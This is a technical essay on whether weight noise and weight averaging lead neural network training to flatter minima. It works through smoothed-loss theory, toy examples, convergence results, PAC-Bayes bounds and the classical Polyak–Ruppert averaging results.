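# Weight Noise and Weight Averaging as Routes to Flatter Minima: The Theory, the Experiments and Their Limits

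## Loss surfaces, weight noise, weight averaging and the claim that joins them

Weight noise and weight averaging are two changes to standard neural network training that require little extra computation. Training makes many small corrections to a network's weights, the adjustable numbers it contains. Weight noise means randomly perturbing the weights during training. Weight averaging means keeping the mean of the values the weights take during training instead of their final values. Both ideas date from the late 1980s and early 1990s, and researchers have credited them with much the same benefits: a smoother training problem, a "flatter" solution, faster training and better performance on new data. Some of these claims can be true even if others are false.

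### The surface and the descent

The loss, L(w), is a single number that measures how badly the network with weights w does on average over its training examples. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so one can picture L as a landscape, called the loss surface (or error surface in older papers), in which position stands for the weights and height for the loss. This picture is literal for a network with two weights, and most of the geographical words below come from that case, but it is only an analogy for a network with a billion.

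The gradient of L is the list of its slopes, one per weight. It points uphill, so a small step against it goes down. Computing it over the whole training set is expensive, and in practice nearly everyone uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a relative of it: draw a random batch of examples, compute the gradient g on that batch alone, and update

w ← w − ηg,

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give 32 to 512 examples as the typical batch. A batch that small yields a gradient that is only roughly right, so the weights never quite come to rest. At the bottom of a hollow they go on jittering, and a larger η makes the jitter worse. The usual cure is learning-rate annealing, which means shrinking η towards the end of training.

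A minimum is a point from which no small move leads down. Getting to one can be slow. On a plateau, the loss is still high but the gradient is close to zero, so the steps are tiny. A ravine is steep in some directions and nearly level in others, but one learning rate has to serve for both. For example, if the loss is ½(100a² + b²), where a and b are weights, and the learning rate is 0.019, each step multiplies a by −0.9 and b by 0.981. So a jumps from one wall of the ravine to the other at every step, while b needs about 36 steps to get halfway to the bottom. Raising the rate above 0.02 would not help, because the jumps would then grow without limit.

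Deep networks appear to have loss surfaces of this kind. *AMUSE* (2026), which proposes a new training algorithm, describes the current view that a few directions of high curvature form steep valley walls, while the many remaining directions form a flatter floor where most of the useful progress happens. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) conjectured that language models descend such a "river valley" during pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict text. They split the loss into the loss at the river and the extra loss from the weights' height above it. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the measured loss up, but it also moves them along the river faster. When the learning rate is lowered, or annealed, the weights settle towards the river and the loss falls sharply. Averaging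 the weights should cancel out the bouncing and have a similar effect without changing the learning rate, which is one reason averaging and annealing are hard to tell apart in experiments.

### Curvature, flatness and basins

The slope is zero at every minimum, but minima differ in their curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move away. With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction of the move. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of L, gives the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum.

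*On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) contains an example small enough to work by hand. A network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and it should return the input unchanged. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², so every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum with zero loss. On that curve the Hessian has diagonal entries 2w₂² and 2w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 2. Its eigenvalues are 0 in the direction along the curve and 2(w₁² + w₂²) in the direction across it. The second eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, ¼). The minimum at (4, ¼) is therefore about eight times as sharp, even though the network computes the same function at both points, which critics of flatness emphasize.

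Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly, so a flatter minimum is one where it rises less. Researchers do not agree on how to measure this. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Keskar and colleagues found that eigenvalues took too much computation for their networks, so they searched for the highest loss inside a small box around the solution. Others estimate the volume of the low-loss region. These measures can rank two solutions differently, so calling one "flatter" means little without naming the measure.

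A basin is a connected region of low loss around a minimum. Kaddour and colleagues place two solutions in the same basin if the straight line between them crosses no barrier of high loss. The straight line matters in the two-weight network, where the curve of minima joins the zero-loss points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4), but the loss is over 12 halfway along the line between them, at about (2.1, 2.1).

### Two operations and two kinds of average

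Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, set out weight noise in its plainest form. At each step one draws a batch as usual, and also a random perturbation ε, most often from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread σ for every weight. One computes the gradient at the shaken weights, w + ε. Then one applies the step to the unshaken weights w and throws ε away. Over many draws, these steps lead down a different surface from the original one, the smoothed loss

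E[L(w + ε)],

where E stands for the average over all perturbations. Mathematically this is a convolution of the loss with the noise distribution: the height of the new surface at any point is an average of the old heights around it, much as a blurred photograph averages neighbouring dots. Nobody computes that average in full for a large network. One draw per step is common, and the long run of steps does the averaging.

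In the two-weight network, the original loss is the same at (1, 1) and (4, ¼). With noise of spread 0.1, the smoothed loss is about 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 0.16 at (4, ¼), so minimizing it favors (1, 1).

Noise can also enter training through the inputs or the gradient, and results for one kind of noise may not hold for another. Murray and Edwards (1992), in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, pointed out that noise on an input disturbs all the connections leaving that input together, whereas weight noise disturbs each connection separately. Gradient noise, which SGD already has because it uses small batches, changes the step but not the point at which the gradient is computed.

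Weight averaging takes the weights from n different moments of one run and forms their mean, w̄. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, trace the idea to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. The versions in use today differ mainly in which moments count:

- Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) gives equal shares to weights collected while SGD runs at a constant or cyclical learning rate.
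- An exponential moving average (EMA) updates the mean as w̄ ← γw̄ + (1 − γ)w, with γ a little below 1, so that older weights fade out.
- Latest weight averaging (LAWA) takes the mean over a moving window of recent checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights.

In all three, the mean is a by-product of the run and does not affect it.

"Averaging" therefore covers two different operations. Weight noise averages the loss over the neighbourhood of one set of weights. Weight averaging averages the positions of several sets of weights, and the loss that counts is the loss at the mean position, L(w̄). This can be lower or higher than the mean of the losses at those positions. In the ravine above, if a jumps between +0.1 and −0.1 while b is already zero, the mean of the two losses is 0.5, but the loss at the mean position is zero. For the points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4), the mean of the losses is zero,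 but the loss at the mean position is over 12. Averaging positions helps where the surface between them is bowl-shaped, and can do great harm where it is not. Weight noise changes the surface on which training descends, while weight averaging leaves the descent unchanged and changes which point one keeps.

### The claim in five parts

1. *Noise smooths the surface.* Murray and Edwards wrote of noise terms that "sculpt the error function to favour faster learning".
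2. *Averaging moves the weights to a more central point.* Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, held that SGD at a constant or cyclical learning rate travels around the edge of a set of good weights without reaching its middle, and that the mean of the visited points lies inside.
3. *The point reached is flatter.* For noise, the supposed reason is that blurring raises narrow hollows more than wide ones. For averaging, Kaddour and colleagues give the intuition that gradients near a flat minimum are small, so that many of the visited points lie in the flat region and pull the mean towards it.
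4. *Training gets there sooner.* Murray and Edwards made this claim for noise. Kaddour (2022), in *Stop Wasting My Time!*, made it for the averaging of recent checkpoints.
5. *The model does better on new data.* The usual yardstick is performance on a test set that played no part in training. The difference between performance on the training data and on unseen data is the generalisation gap.

Ajroldi and colleagues distinguish two ways to compare methods. One can fix a target score and measure how long each method takes to reach it, or fix the training budget and compare the final scores. Averaging doesn't speed up the training run itself, since the mean does not feed back into it, but it makes a good model available earlier. Annealing the learning rate earlier might have produced that model too, so a reported saving in training time means little unless one knows the learning rate schedule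 of the run it is compared with.

### Why flatness might help

The third part does not imply the fifth. The flat minima hypothesis would connect them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) defines it as the claim that minima generalise better if one can perturb their weights without a significant rise in training loss. The paper separates this from the volume hypothesis, which holds that gradient descent tends to find minima of large volume. Either could be true without the other. There are two usual arguments for the flat minima hypothesis.

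*Keeping Neural Networks Simple* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) explains the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. Describing a neural network means writing down its weights. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) and the longer *Flat Minima* (1997) connect this principle to the shape of the loss surface. Weights at a sharp minimum need many digits because a small rounding error ruins the fit, so a flat minimum, where rough values are enough, takes fewer bits to describe.

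To make this exact, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew a box around the solution, with edges parallel to the weight axes, inside which the error stays below a tolerable level. Half the box's edge along axis i, Δwᵢ, is the precision that weight i requires, and the description length in bits is the sum of −log Δwᵢ over all weights. With logarithms to base two, doubling every tolerance saves one bit per weight. If networks with short descriptions generalise better, then flat minima should too. Oddly, the two minima of the two-weight network are equally flat by this measure. The first weight tolerates four times as large a change at (4, ¼) as at (1, 1), and the second a quarter as large, so the first needs two fewer bits and the second two more.

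The other argument starts from the fact that the training set is only a sample. The loss over all the data the network might ever meet is a slightly different surface, and one may suppose that it has nearly the same shape but sits a little to one side. A network at the bottom of the training surface is then a little way up the slope of the test surface. If the displacement is δ, the extra loss is at most about

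½ λ_max ‖δ‖²,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and ‖δ‖ is the length of the displacement. *ZENITH* (2026) derives this from a second-order expansion around the minimum, where the slope is zero and only the curvature term remains. For the two-weight network and a displacement of 0.1 in the worst direction, the penalty is 0.02 at (1, 1) and 0.16 at (4, ¼).

*Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) turns the supposition into a formal assumption that the displacement is random, equally likely to go either way along each axis, and that the two surfaces match closely once it is undone. In its experiments, a shift of 0.4 along one direction through the weights of ResNet-110, an image-recognition network, cut the largest mismatch between the training and test curves from 0.223 to 0.0335. The paper reports similar matches for other directions, models and datasets.

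The shifted-surface argument also connects directly to weight noise. If the displacement δ is random, the expected test loss at w is the average of L(w + δ) over all displacements, which is again the smoothed loss. Training with weight noise would then amount to training on the expected test loss, provided the noise had the same distribution as the displacement.

Both arguments are hypotheses. The description-length argument holds only if networks with short descriptions generalise better. The shifted-surface argument holds only if the two surfaces differ mainly by a displacement, and if that displacement is about as large at a sharp minimum as at a flat one.

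### Which evidence bears on which part

We can prove mathematically that weight noise smooths the loss surface, since the convolution holds for any loss. We still need to work out which obstacles the smoothing removes and how much noise that takes. We can also prove when weight averaging reaches a central point on an idealised surface, but for real networks we have to plot the loss around the averaged weights. To test whether either method leads to flatter minima, we need to compare flatness at the end of training, using a stated measure, across runs that differ only in the noise or the averaging.

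Claims about speed rest on counts of training steps or hours. In the 1990s these came from small simulations. More recently they have come from timed benchmarks and language-model pretraining runs, where a fair comparison depends on how well the ordinary run was tuned and annealed. Test scores can show that a model does better on new data, but not why. Attributing the improvement to flatness requires experiments that vary flatness while holding the rest of training fixed, or comparisons across many models that check whether the flatter ones generalise better.

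## Theory of weight noise and what smoothing does to ripples, ravines and plateaus

Training with weight noise moves downhill on the smoothed loss, E[L(w + ε)]. Any effect of the noise on training speed or flatness must come from the shape of the smoothed loss or from the randomness of the steps. When the noise is small, a short calculation gives this shape.

### The smoothed loss for small noise

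Suppose that ε is Gaussian, with mean zero and the same variance σ² for each of the d weights. Expanding the loss around w gives

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·∇L(w) + ½ εᵀHε,

where ∇L is the gradient and H the Hessian at w. Now average over ε. The first-order term disappears, because a perturbation and its opposite are equally likely. In the second-order term, the products of perturbations to two different weights average to zero, and the square of each perturbation averages to σ². Only the diagonal entries of the Hessian survive, and their sum is the trace:

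E[L(w + ε)] ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2)·Tr(H).

This holds for any loss with continuous second derivatives, with an error that shrinks faster than σ², as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*. Small weight noise therefore acts as a penalty on total curvature, without the need to compute second derivatives.

The approximation needs noise that is small compared with the distance over which the curvature changes. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, assume bounded third derivatives, which makes the error of order σ³. They use a separate, piece-by-piece analysis for networks whose loss has kinks. The formula can be very accurate on trained networks. Zhang, Li and Ju (2024), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, compared its prediction with the measured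 rise in loss, averaged over 100 random perturbations, for three fine-tuned networks of different kinds. The error was below 3% with σ between 0.007 and 0.05, depending on the network.

Even a small σ can produce a large perturbation when a network has many weights. The squared length of ε is the sum of d squares, each averaging σ², so the length is about σ√d. With σ = 0.01, a network of 11 million weights moves a distance of about 33 at every draw, and one of a billion weights moves about 316. General bounds on the error depend on the cube of this length, so what counts as a small σ may shrink as networks grow. The perturbation is long because it has so many components, but its component along any direction fixed in advance has a standard deviation of only σ.

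### Ripples

Smoothing works best on ripples. Take a single weight and the loss

L(w) = ½w² + 0.05·cos(20w),

a bowl with a small wave on it. The wave is only 0.05 high, but it is steep enough to create six local minima, at about ±0.15, ±0.45 and ±0.74, and gradient descent with small steps stops in whichever it meets first. Gaussian noise multiplies a wave cos(kw) by exp(−k²σ²/2) and leaves its wavelength alone. With k = 20 and σ = 0.15 the factor is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. The bowl itself only rises by a constant.

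| σ | Ripple multiplied by | Local minima left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.011 | 1 |

The last two minima merge at σ ≈ 0.12. How much smoothing shrinks a ripple depends on the ripple's wavelength relative to σ. Noise with σ = 0.15 nearly removes this ripple, whose wavelength is 0.31, but it would leave 96% of the amplitude of one ten times as wide.

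The trace formula fails here. At σ = 0.15 it predicts that the ripple is multiplied by 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, which would turn it upside down and make it 3.5 times as high. The curvature penalty is derived for perturbations much smaller than the features of the surface, whereas removing ripples takes perturbations about the same size as the features. An argument that uses both effects at once therefore needs a surface with some features much larger than the noise and others about the same size as it.

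The one minimum that remains after smoothing is at w = 0, where the original loss has a local maximum of 0.05. The original loss is lowest at about w = ±0.15, where it is −0.038. Noise brings the weight close to these points, but the weight can settle into one of them only after the noise is reduced or stopped.

### Ravines

For the ravine ½(100a² + b²), the trace is 101 everywhere, so smoothing adds 50.5σ² to the loss at every point and leaves the slopes and curvatures unchanged. With the same learning rate of 0.019, descent along b is therefore as slow as before.

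In practice, noise makes this ravine worse because each step uses a single draw. Each step sends a to −0.9a − 1.9ε, where ε is the perturbation of a, so a keeps bouncing and its variance settles at 19σ². With σ = 0.1, this adds 9.5 to the average loss, while smoothing itself adds only about 0.5. A lower learning rate would reduce this variance but also slow progress along b.

Smoothing can change the ratio of curvatures in a ravine that isn't quadratic. The Hessian of the smoothed loss at w is the average of the original Hessian over the neighbourhood of w, so the ratio can change wherever the curvatures vary over distances of about σ. For instance, smoothing rounds off a sharp crease along a valley floor. Zhang, Li and Ju cite 2012 work by John Duchi and colleagues showing that smoothing can speed up convergence on convex losses with kinks, provided that one can compute several noisy gradients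 at each step. But averaging doesn't improve the ratio where the walls are smooth and their curvature is steady.

### Plateaus

The simplest plateau is a step. Let the loss be 1 to the right of w = 0 and 0 to the left. Gradient descent that starts on the right never moves, because the slope there is zero. Smoothing turns the step into an S-shaped ramp whose slope at a distance x from the edge is about

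(0.4/σ)·exp(−x²/2σ²).

The slope is 14% of its highest value at a distance of 2σ from the edge, 1% at 3σ and about four millionths at 5σ. Further out, the plateau is practically as flat as it was before smoothing. A larger σ extends the slope further onto the plateau, but it also lowers the highest slope and blurs the rest of the surface. Extra weights don't extend this reach, because the noise in the direction of a given edge has a standard deviation of σ, not σ√d.

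Even near the edge, the slope is hard to use because it comes entirely from draws that land on the other side. At three σ from the edge, that is about one draw in 740, and at five σ, one in 3.5 million. If the step is perfectly sharp, even these draws don't help a method that computes gradients, because the gradient is zero on both sides. Zeroth-order methods, which Zhang and colleagues analyse, compare losses instead. They evaluate the loss at w + ε and w − ε and move along ε in proportion to the difference. On a steep but continuous step, the gradients average to the right slope, but most draws give almost nothing and a few give a very large push. Smoothing doesn't help on a plateau that slopes gently and evenly, because it leaves a straight incline unchanged.

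The mathematics only partly supports the claim that noise smooths away ravines and plateaus. Noise removes ripples if their wavelength is no more than two or three times σ, and it gives a plateau a usable slope within a few σ of an edge. It does not make a smooth ravine any easier to descend, and ravines are central to the "river valley" picture of language-model training. Whether noise speeds up learning, as Murray and Edwards held, depends on which obstacle was slowing the training.

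### How the penalty chooses among minima

The case for flatness is stronger. In the two-weight network, whose loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², one can work out the smoothed loss exactly:

(w₁w₂ − 1)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴.

The middle term is the trace penalty. For a given product p = w₁w₂, it is smallest when the two weights have equal size, where it comes to 2σ²|p|. The lowest point of the smoothed loss therefore has equal weights with a product of 1 − σ², so any noise shifts the solution away from the true minima, where the product is 1. With σ = 0.1 the product is 0.99, and the network is nearly right and nearly as flat as it can be. With σ = 1 the product is zero, and the network's output no longer depends on its input.

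Zhang and colleagues studied a larger version, in which two lists of weights, y and z, replace the two single weights and the loss is ½(y·z − 1)². Ordinary gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between the squared lengths of y and z constant, so it ends at a minimum as lopsided as its starting point. They proved that under their zeroth-order method the expected difference decays at a rate of 2σ² per unit of training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate). With σ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the expected difference halves in about 3,500 steps. In their simulation with lists of 100 weights, a larger σ flattened the solution more but left a larger error in the loss.

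In models with a simple structure, the penalty is one statisticians already use. An example is the |p| above, since penalising absolute values pushes coefficients towards exactly zero. Orvieto and colleagues (2023) derived this penalty for regression models in which each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights. The result is the lasso, a standard method for selecting a few relevant inputs. For linear networks with two layers, they obtained the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours matrices of low rank. If noise helps such models on new data, the simplicity of the function can explain the benefit, and we need not assume that flatness is good in itself.

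Two changes to the set-up remove the preference. The first is to make the noise proportional to each weight, as in DropConnect, a training method that randomly sets weights to zero. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, showed that the Gaussian version penalises ½Σwⱼ²Hⱼⱼ, so each curvature counts in proportion to the square of its weight. In the two-weight network this comes to 2 at every minimum, so the noise doesn't push the weights from the sharp minimum at (4, ¼) towards the flatter one at (1, 1).

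The second is to add an explicit penalty to the loss. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that when networks that multiply a chain of single weights are trained with such a penalty, all their global minima almost always have the same Hessian eigenvalues. A penalty on the trace then cannot favour one global minimum over another. People commonly penalise the size of the weights in training, so results for unpenalised losses may overstate what noise adds.

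### Where the noise enters the update

Noise that enters at a different point in the update can lose the trace penalty altogether. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, compared two rules. In perturbed gradient descent (PGD), one takes an ordinary step and then adds a fresh perturbation ξ, which stays in the weights:

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇L(wₙ) + ξₙ₊₁.

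In their alternative, Anti-PGD, each step also removes the previous perturbation:

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇L(wₙ) + (ξₙ₊₁ − ξₙ).

The name comes from the fact that consecutive additions are now negatively correlated, with a coefficient of −½. To see what the change does, subtract the current perturbation from the weights and follow zₙ = wₙ − ξₙ instead. The new perturbation cancels, and what remains is

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − η∇L(zₙ + ξₙ).

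This is the simplest form of weight noise, with z as the unperturbed weights. On average, each step descends the modified loss L̃ = L + (σ²/2)·Tr(H), up to an error that depends on the third moment of the noise. By contrast, the average PGD step from any point is an ordinary gradient step, with no trace term.

PGD also accumulates its noise. Suppose that in some direction each gradient step leaves 99% of the distance to the minimum. The variance then grows to about 50σ² under PGD but stays near σ² under Anti-PGD. In a perfectly flat direction, PGD follows a random walk whose variance grows without limit, while the perturbations in Anti-PGD cancel except for the first and the last.

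Orvieto and colleagues (2022) proved a convergence theorem for Anti-PGD. It assumes that

- the loss has a lower bound and continuous fourth derivatives, and its third derivatives change at a rate of at most β;
- each coordinate of the noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability;
- for a small target accuracy τ, the learning rate is proportional to τ/σ² and below 1/β, and the number of steps N is at least of order σ²/τ².

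Then the squared gradient of the modified loss, averaged over the run, satisfies

E[(1/N) Σ ‖∇L̃(zₙ)‖²] ≤ O(τ) + O(σ³).

The first version of the paper lacked the O(σ³) term because of a mistake in the proof. The correction matters because the corrected theorem can't by itself rule out that Anti-PGD ends at sharp minima. It shows only that Anti-PGD reaches points where the modified loss is nearly level. At an ordinary minimum of L, however sharp, the gradient of L̃ consists only of the trace part, which is of order σ², so its square is of order σ⁴ and already within the bound for small σ. The evidence that Anti-PGD prefers flat minima must come from the average step, from experiments (the paper reports flatter minima and better test scores than PGD on an image network) and from an example simple enough to solve.

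### The widening valley

The example is the loss

L(u, v) = ½v²‖u‖²,

where v is a single weight and u is a list of d weights. Every point with v = 0 is a minimum with zero loss, so these points form a perfectly level valley floor. The trace is dv² + ‖u‖², which on the floor is just ‖u‖². The valley gets wider as u gets shorter, and the flattest place is u = 0.

Plain gradient descent gets stuck. When u is long, v shrinks to zero quickly and u hardly moves, and once v is zero there is no slope left. Noise on v restores a slope, since the gradient with respect to u is v²u and always points towards a longer u. Descending against it makes u shorter. Noise on u works against this, because each of the d components takes its own random walk, and together the random walks lengthen u. In PGD the second effect wins once d is large enough. Anti-PGD escapes the problem, as one can see from the smoothed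 loss,

½(v² + σ²)(‖u‖² + dσ²).

Along v = 0 this is no longer level. It slopes towards u = 0 with a strength proportional to σ².

Orvieto and colleagues (2022) turned this into a theorem. Training starts on the valley floor with ‖u‖² = D, where D is large. For a fixed α between 0 and 1, the learning rate is α/(2D) and the noise is again ±σ, with σ² at most the smaller of α³D/2 and D/(8α). PGD raises the long-run average of ‖u‖² to at least D/α if d is at least 2/α². Anti-PGD lowers it to at most αD for any d, provided that σ² is also at most αD/(2d).

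For example, take D = 100, α = ¼ and d = 100. If σ is at most about 0.35, PGD ends with an average ‖u‖² of 400 or more and Anti-PGD with 25 or less. The limit on σ is again a limit on σ√d, because the squared length of the whole perturbation, dσ², must not exceed half of αD. Larger networks therefore need smaller noise per weight, and smaller noise gives a weaker pull towards the flat end. The theorem is also slightly weaker than the paper's summary, which says that Anti-PGD converges to the flattest minimum. The theorem puts the average below a chosen fraction α of the starting value, and getting closer to zero requires a smaller α, which means less noise.

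The valley is idealised, with a straight floor and a width that changes steadily. Orvieto and colleagues (2022) connect it to a network with one hidden unit that has to learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. The weights on those inputs correspond to u, so in that network moving to the flat end also improves predictions on new data.

### How long flattening takes

In the example above, the pull shortens u by only about 0.016% per step at the largest permitted noise, so halving its length takes about 4,000 steps. Shalova and colleagues found the same slowness in a much wider class of losses. They assume that the network has so many weights that its zero-loss points form a smooth, continuous set, that training starts near that set, and that the learning rate and the noise shrink towards zero.

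Training then has two phases. The weights first fall to the zero-loss set in about 1/η steps, then drift along it toward lower values of the trace over about 1/(ησ²) steps. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the first phase takes roughly a hundred steps and the second roughly ten thousand.

The drift is slower still when the noise enters through the gradient or the training labels, taking about 1/(η²σ²) steps, or a million with the same numbers. Gradient noise also makes the weights wander at random along the zero-loss set while moving towards a smaller product of the non-zero curvatures, whereas weight noise reduces their sum. SGD's minibatch noise produces no movement on either time scale in the limit of vanishing step size. All these results assume that limit, but real training uses steps large enough to behave differently.

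Several groups have proved bounds on the number of steps needed to reach a flat minimum. Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra (2023), in *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations*, call a minimum flat if no small move along the set of minima reduces the trace, to first order. They restrict the comparison to minima of the loss because the trace can be smallest elsewhere. In the two-weight network, it is smallest at (0, 0), where the loss is 1. Their algorithm takes ordinary steps until the gradient is small. It then adds a gradient computed at randomly perturbed weights, after removing the component along the ordinary gradient so that the search for flatness does not undo the descent.

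When it starts near the minima of a loss with four continuous derivatives, this algorithm needs at most on the order of 1/τ³ steps to find an approximately flat minimum, where τ is the distance allowed from the true minimum. A second algorithm perturbs the weights along the gradient of one randomly chosen training example. It resembles sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains on the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. For large d, the second algorithm's bound is far lower, of order 1/(dτ²), because a random perturbation spreads over all d directions, most of which may be nearly level, whereas the gradients of single examples point along the curved ones. By this analysis, purely random noise is an inefficient way to look for flat minima, but comparing two upper bounds can't prove that one method is slower.

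Ahn and colleagues' definition is local. Zhang and colleagues proved that their zeroth-order method approaches the minimum with the lowest trace of any minimum, but they had to assume a convex loss, which does not hold even for the two-weight network. Their bound on the number of steps is of order d⁴/τ², where τ is now the permitted excess in the trace. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the bound by 16, so it is little help in estimating how long the method would take on a network with millions of weights.

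Zhang, Li and Ju give the most direct result on the speed claim. After T steps of their noise method, the average squared gradient of the smoothed loss is at most of order 1/√T, and they constructed a loss on which it shrinks no faster. At that rate, halving it takes about four times as many steps. The bound contains the variance of the ordinary batch gradients plus a term proportional to dσ², the squared length of the perturbation, so more noise makes the bound larger. The bound uses the steepness of the original loss throughout, so it doesn't account for any ripples that the noise removes. Still, it gives no reason to think that weight noise speeds up training in general.

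### Noise in the gradient estimate

The trace penalty is an average over many draws, and a single draw can hide it. Expanding the gradient at the shaken weights gives

∇L(w + ε) ≈ ∇L(w) + Hε + a term of second order in ε.

The last term produces the penalty, and its size is proportional to σ². The middle term averages to zero, but on any single draw its size is proportional to σ. At σ = 0.01, σ is a hundred times σ², so the penalty's contribution to each step can be tiny compared with the noise from the middle term.

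Zhang, Li and Ju remove the middle term, Hε, by computing the gradient at both w + ε and w − ε and averaging the two. Hε has opposite signs at the two points, so it cancels, while the second-order term stays. They call the method noise stability optimisation. Each step takes two gradient computations, as in SAM, and averaging over several pairs reduces the randomness further. The smoothed loss is exactly the same as with one-sided noise, so any difference in results must come from the randomness of the steps. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) also credits the two-sided version with better control of the trace.

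Weight noise causes a separate problem in wide networks. The σ⁴ term in the smoothed loss of the two-weight network comes from the product of the two perturbations. A linear network with d₁ hidden units has d₁ such products for each input and output. Orvieto and colleagues (2023) showed that, with σ fixed, the corresponding term grows in proportion to d₁, while the trace penalty stays bounded. In a linear network this term doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't move the minimum. But it reflects how much the predictions vary between noise draws, and the gradients vary with them.

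Their remedy is to perturb one randomly chosen layer at a time. With M layers, the standard deviation of the noise is raised from σ to σ√M to compensate for the steps on which a layer gets no noise. Perturbations of different layers then never multiply each other, and the penalty keeps its strength. In a small simulation, perturbing all layers at once and perturbing one at a time both minimized the penalized loss of a network with 50 hidden units, but with 300 units only perturbing one at a time came close to the minimum.

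### The link to performance on new data

None of this yet shows that flatter is better. The usual theoretical bridge is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the loss on new data for a whole cloud of weights instead of a single setting. Let Q be a random distribution centred on the trained weights w*, and let P be another distribution, fixed before anyone has looked at the training data. In the form that Orvieto and colleagues (2022) use, with high probability the average loss of the cloud Q on new data is at most the sum of

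- the training loss at w*;
- the expected sharpness, which is the average training loss over the cloud minus the training loss at w*;
- a charge for how far Q has moved from P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions;
- a charge that depends on the number of training examples and on the confidence one wants.

If Q is Gaussian with spread s, the expected sharpness is

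E[L(w* + ε)] − L(w*) ≈ (s²/2)·Tr(H),

the same expression as the penalty from weight noise. Reducing the trace reduces this part of the bound. There is a trade-off in s: if P is Gaussian with the same spread, doubling s cuts the divergence to a quarter and makes the sharpness term four times as large. A flat minimum tolerates a wide cloud, and a wide cloud costs less to specify, much as rough weights take fewer bits in the description-length argument.

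Zhang, Li and Ju derived a version for fine-tuning, where P sits at the pretrained weights. Apart from smaller terms, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most about

√(C·α·r²/n),

where C is the largest possible loss, r limits the distance from the pretrained weights, n is the number of training examples and α is the largest trace of the Hessian for any permitted weights and any example, including unseen ones. They report that the bound has the same scale as the gaps they measured, which is unusual, as many bounds for deep networks exceed the real gap by orders of magnitude. But because α is a maximum over the whole permitted region, the bound is the same for a sharp solution in that region as for a flat one. The paper acknowledges that the theory applies equally to one-sided and two-sided noise, and that only measurements of the Hessian can tell them apart.

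A more basic limitation is that these are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound on the loss does not imply a lower loss. A change that reduces the trace may also increase the distance from P. The two-weight network computes the same function at its minima (1, 1) and (4, ¼), so its loss on any new data is the same at both. Yet for the same spread, the expected sharpness is much larger at (4, ¼). The bound therefore differs between two solutions that perform identically, so it cannot by itself justify preferring the flatter one.

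## Theory of weight averaging and when it finds flatter points

Researchers first developed the theory of weight averaging to work out how close an optimizer can get to a minimum when every gradient is noisy. The theory is older than the interest in flat minima, and its main results do not involve flatness.

### What Polyak–Ruppert averaging guarantees

The classical remedy is to shrink the learning rate during training. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Lakshmanan, 2026) gives the usual conditions: the rates must add up to infinity, so that the weights can travel any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies away. A rate of R/k at step k meets both conditions. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above some positive number in every direction, this schedule can make the excess loss fall in proportion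 to 1/k, and no method achieves a faster rate of decrease.

R is hard to choose. As *Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2015) explains, it has to match the lowest curvature, which may be unknown. With R = 1 and a curvature of 0.1, about a quarter of the initial distance from the minimum remains after a million steps.

Polyak–Ruppert averaging avoids the problem by using larger steps, R/kˢ with s between ½ and 1 and any positive R, and then averaging all the weights visited. With s = ¾, the same million steps cut the initial distance to a few millionths. The larger steps let in more noise, but averaging filters it out. Polyak and Juditsky proved in 1992 that the error of the average, multiplied by √k, approaches a Gaussian distribution with the smallest possible covariance. According to *Optimal non-asymptotic bound of the Ruppert-Polyak averaging without strong convexity*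 (2017), this covariance attains the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on the accuracy of statistical estimates. The limit theorem does not give the number of steps needed, and Butyrin, Moulines and colleagues (2026) are still refining the answer for linear problems in *Sharp Gaussian approximation for Polyak–Ruppert averaged linear stochastic approximation*.

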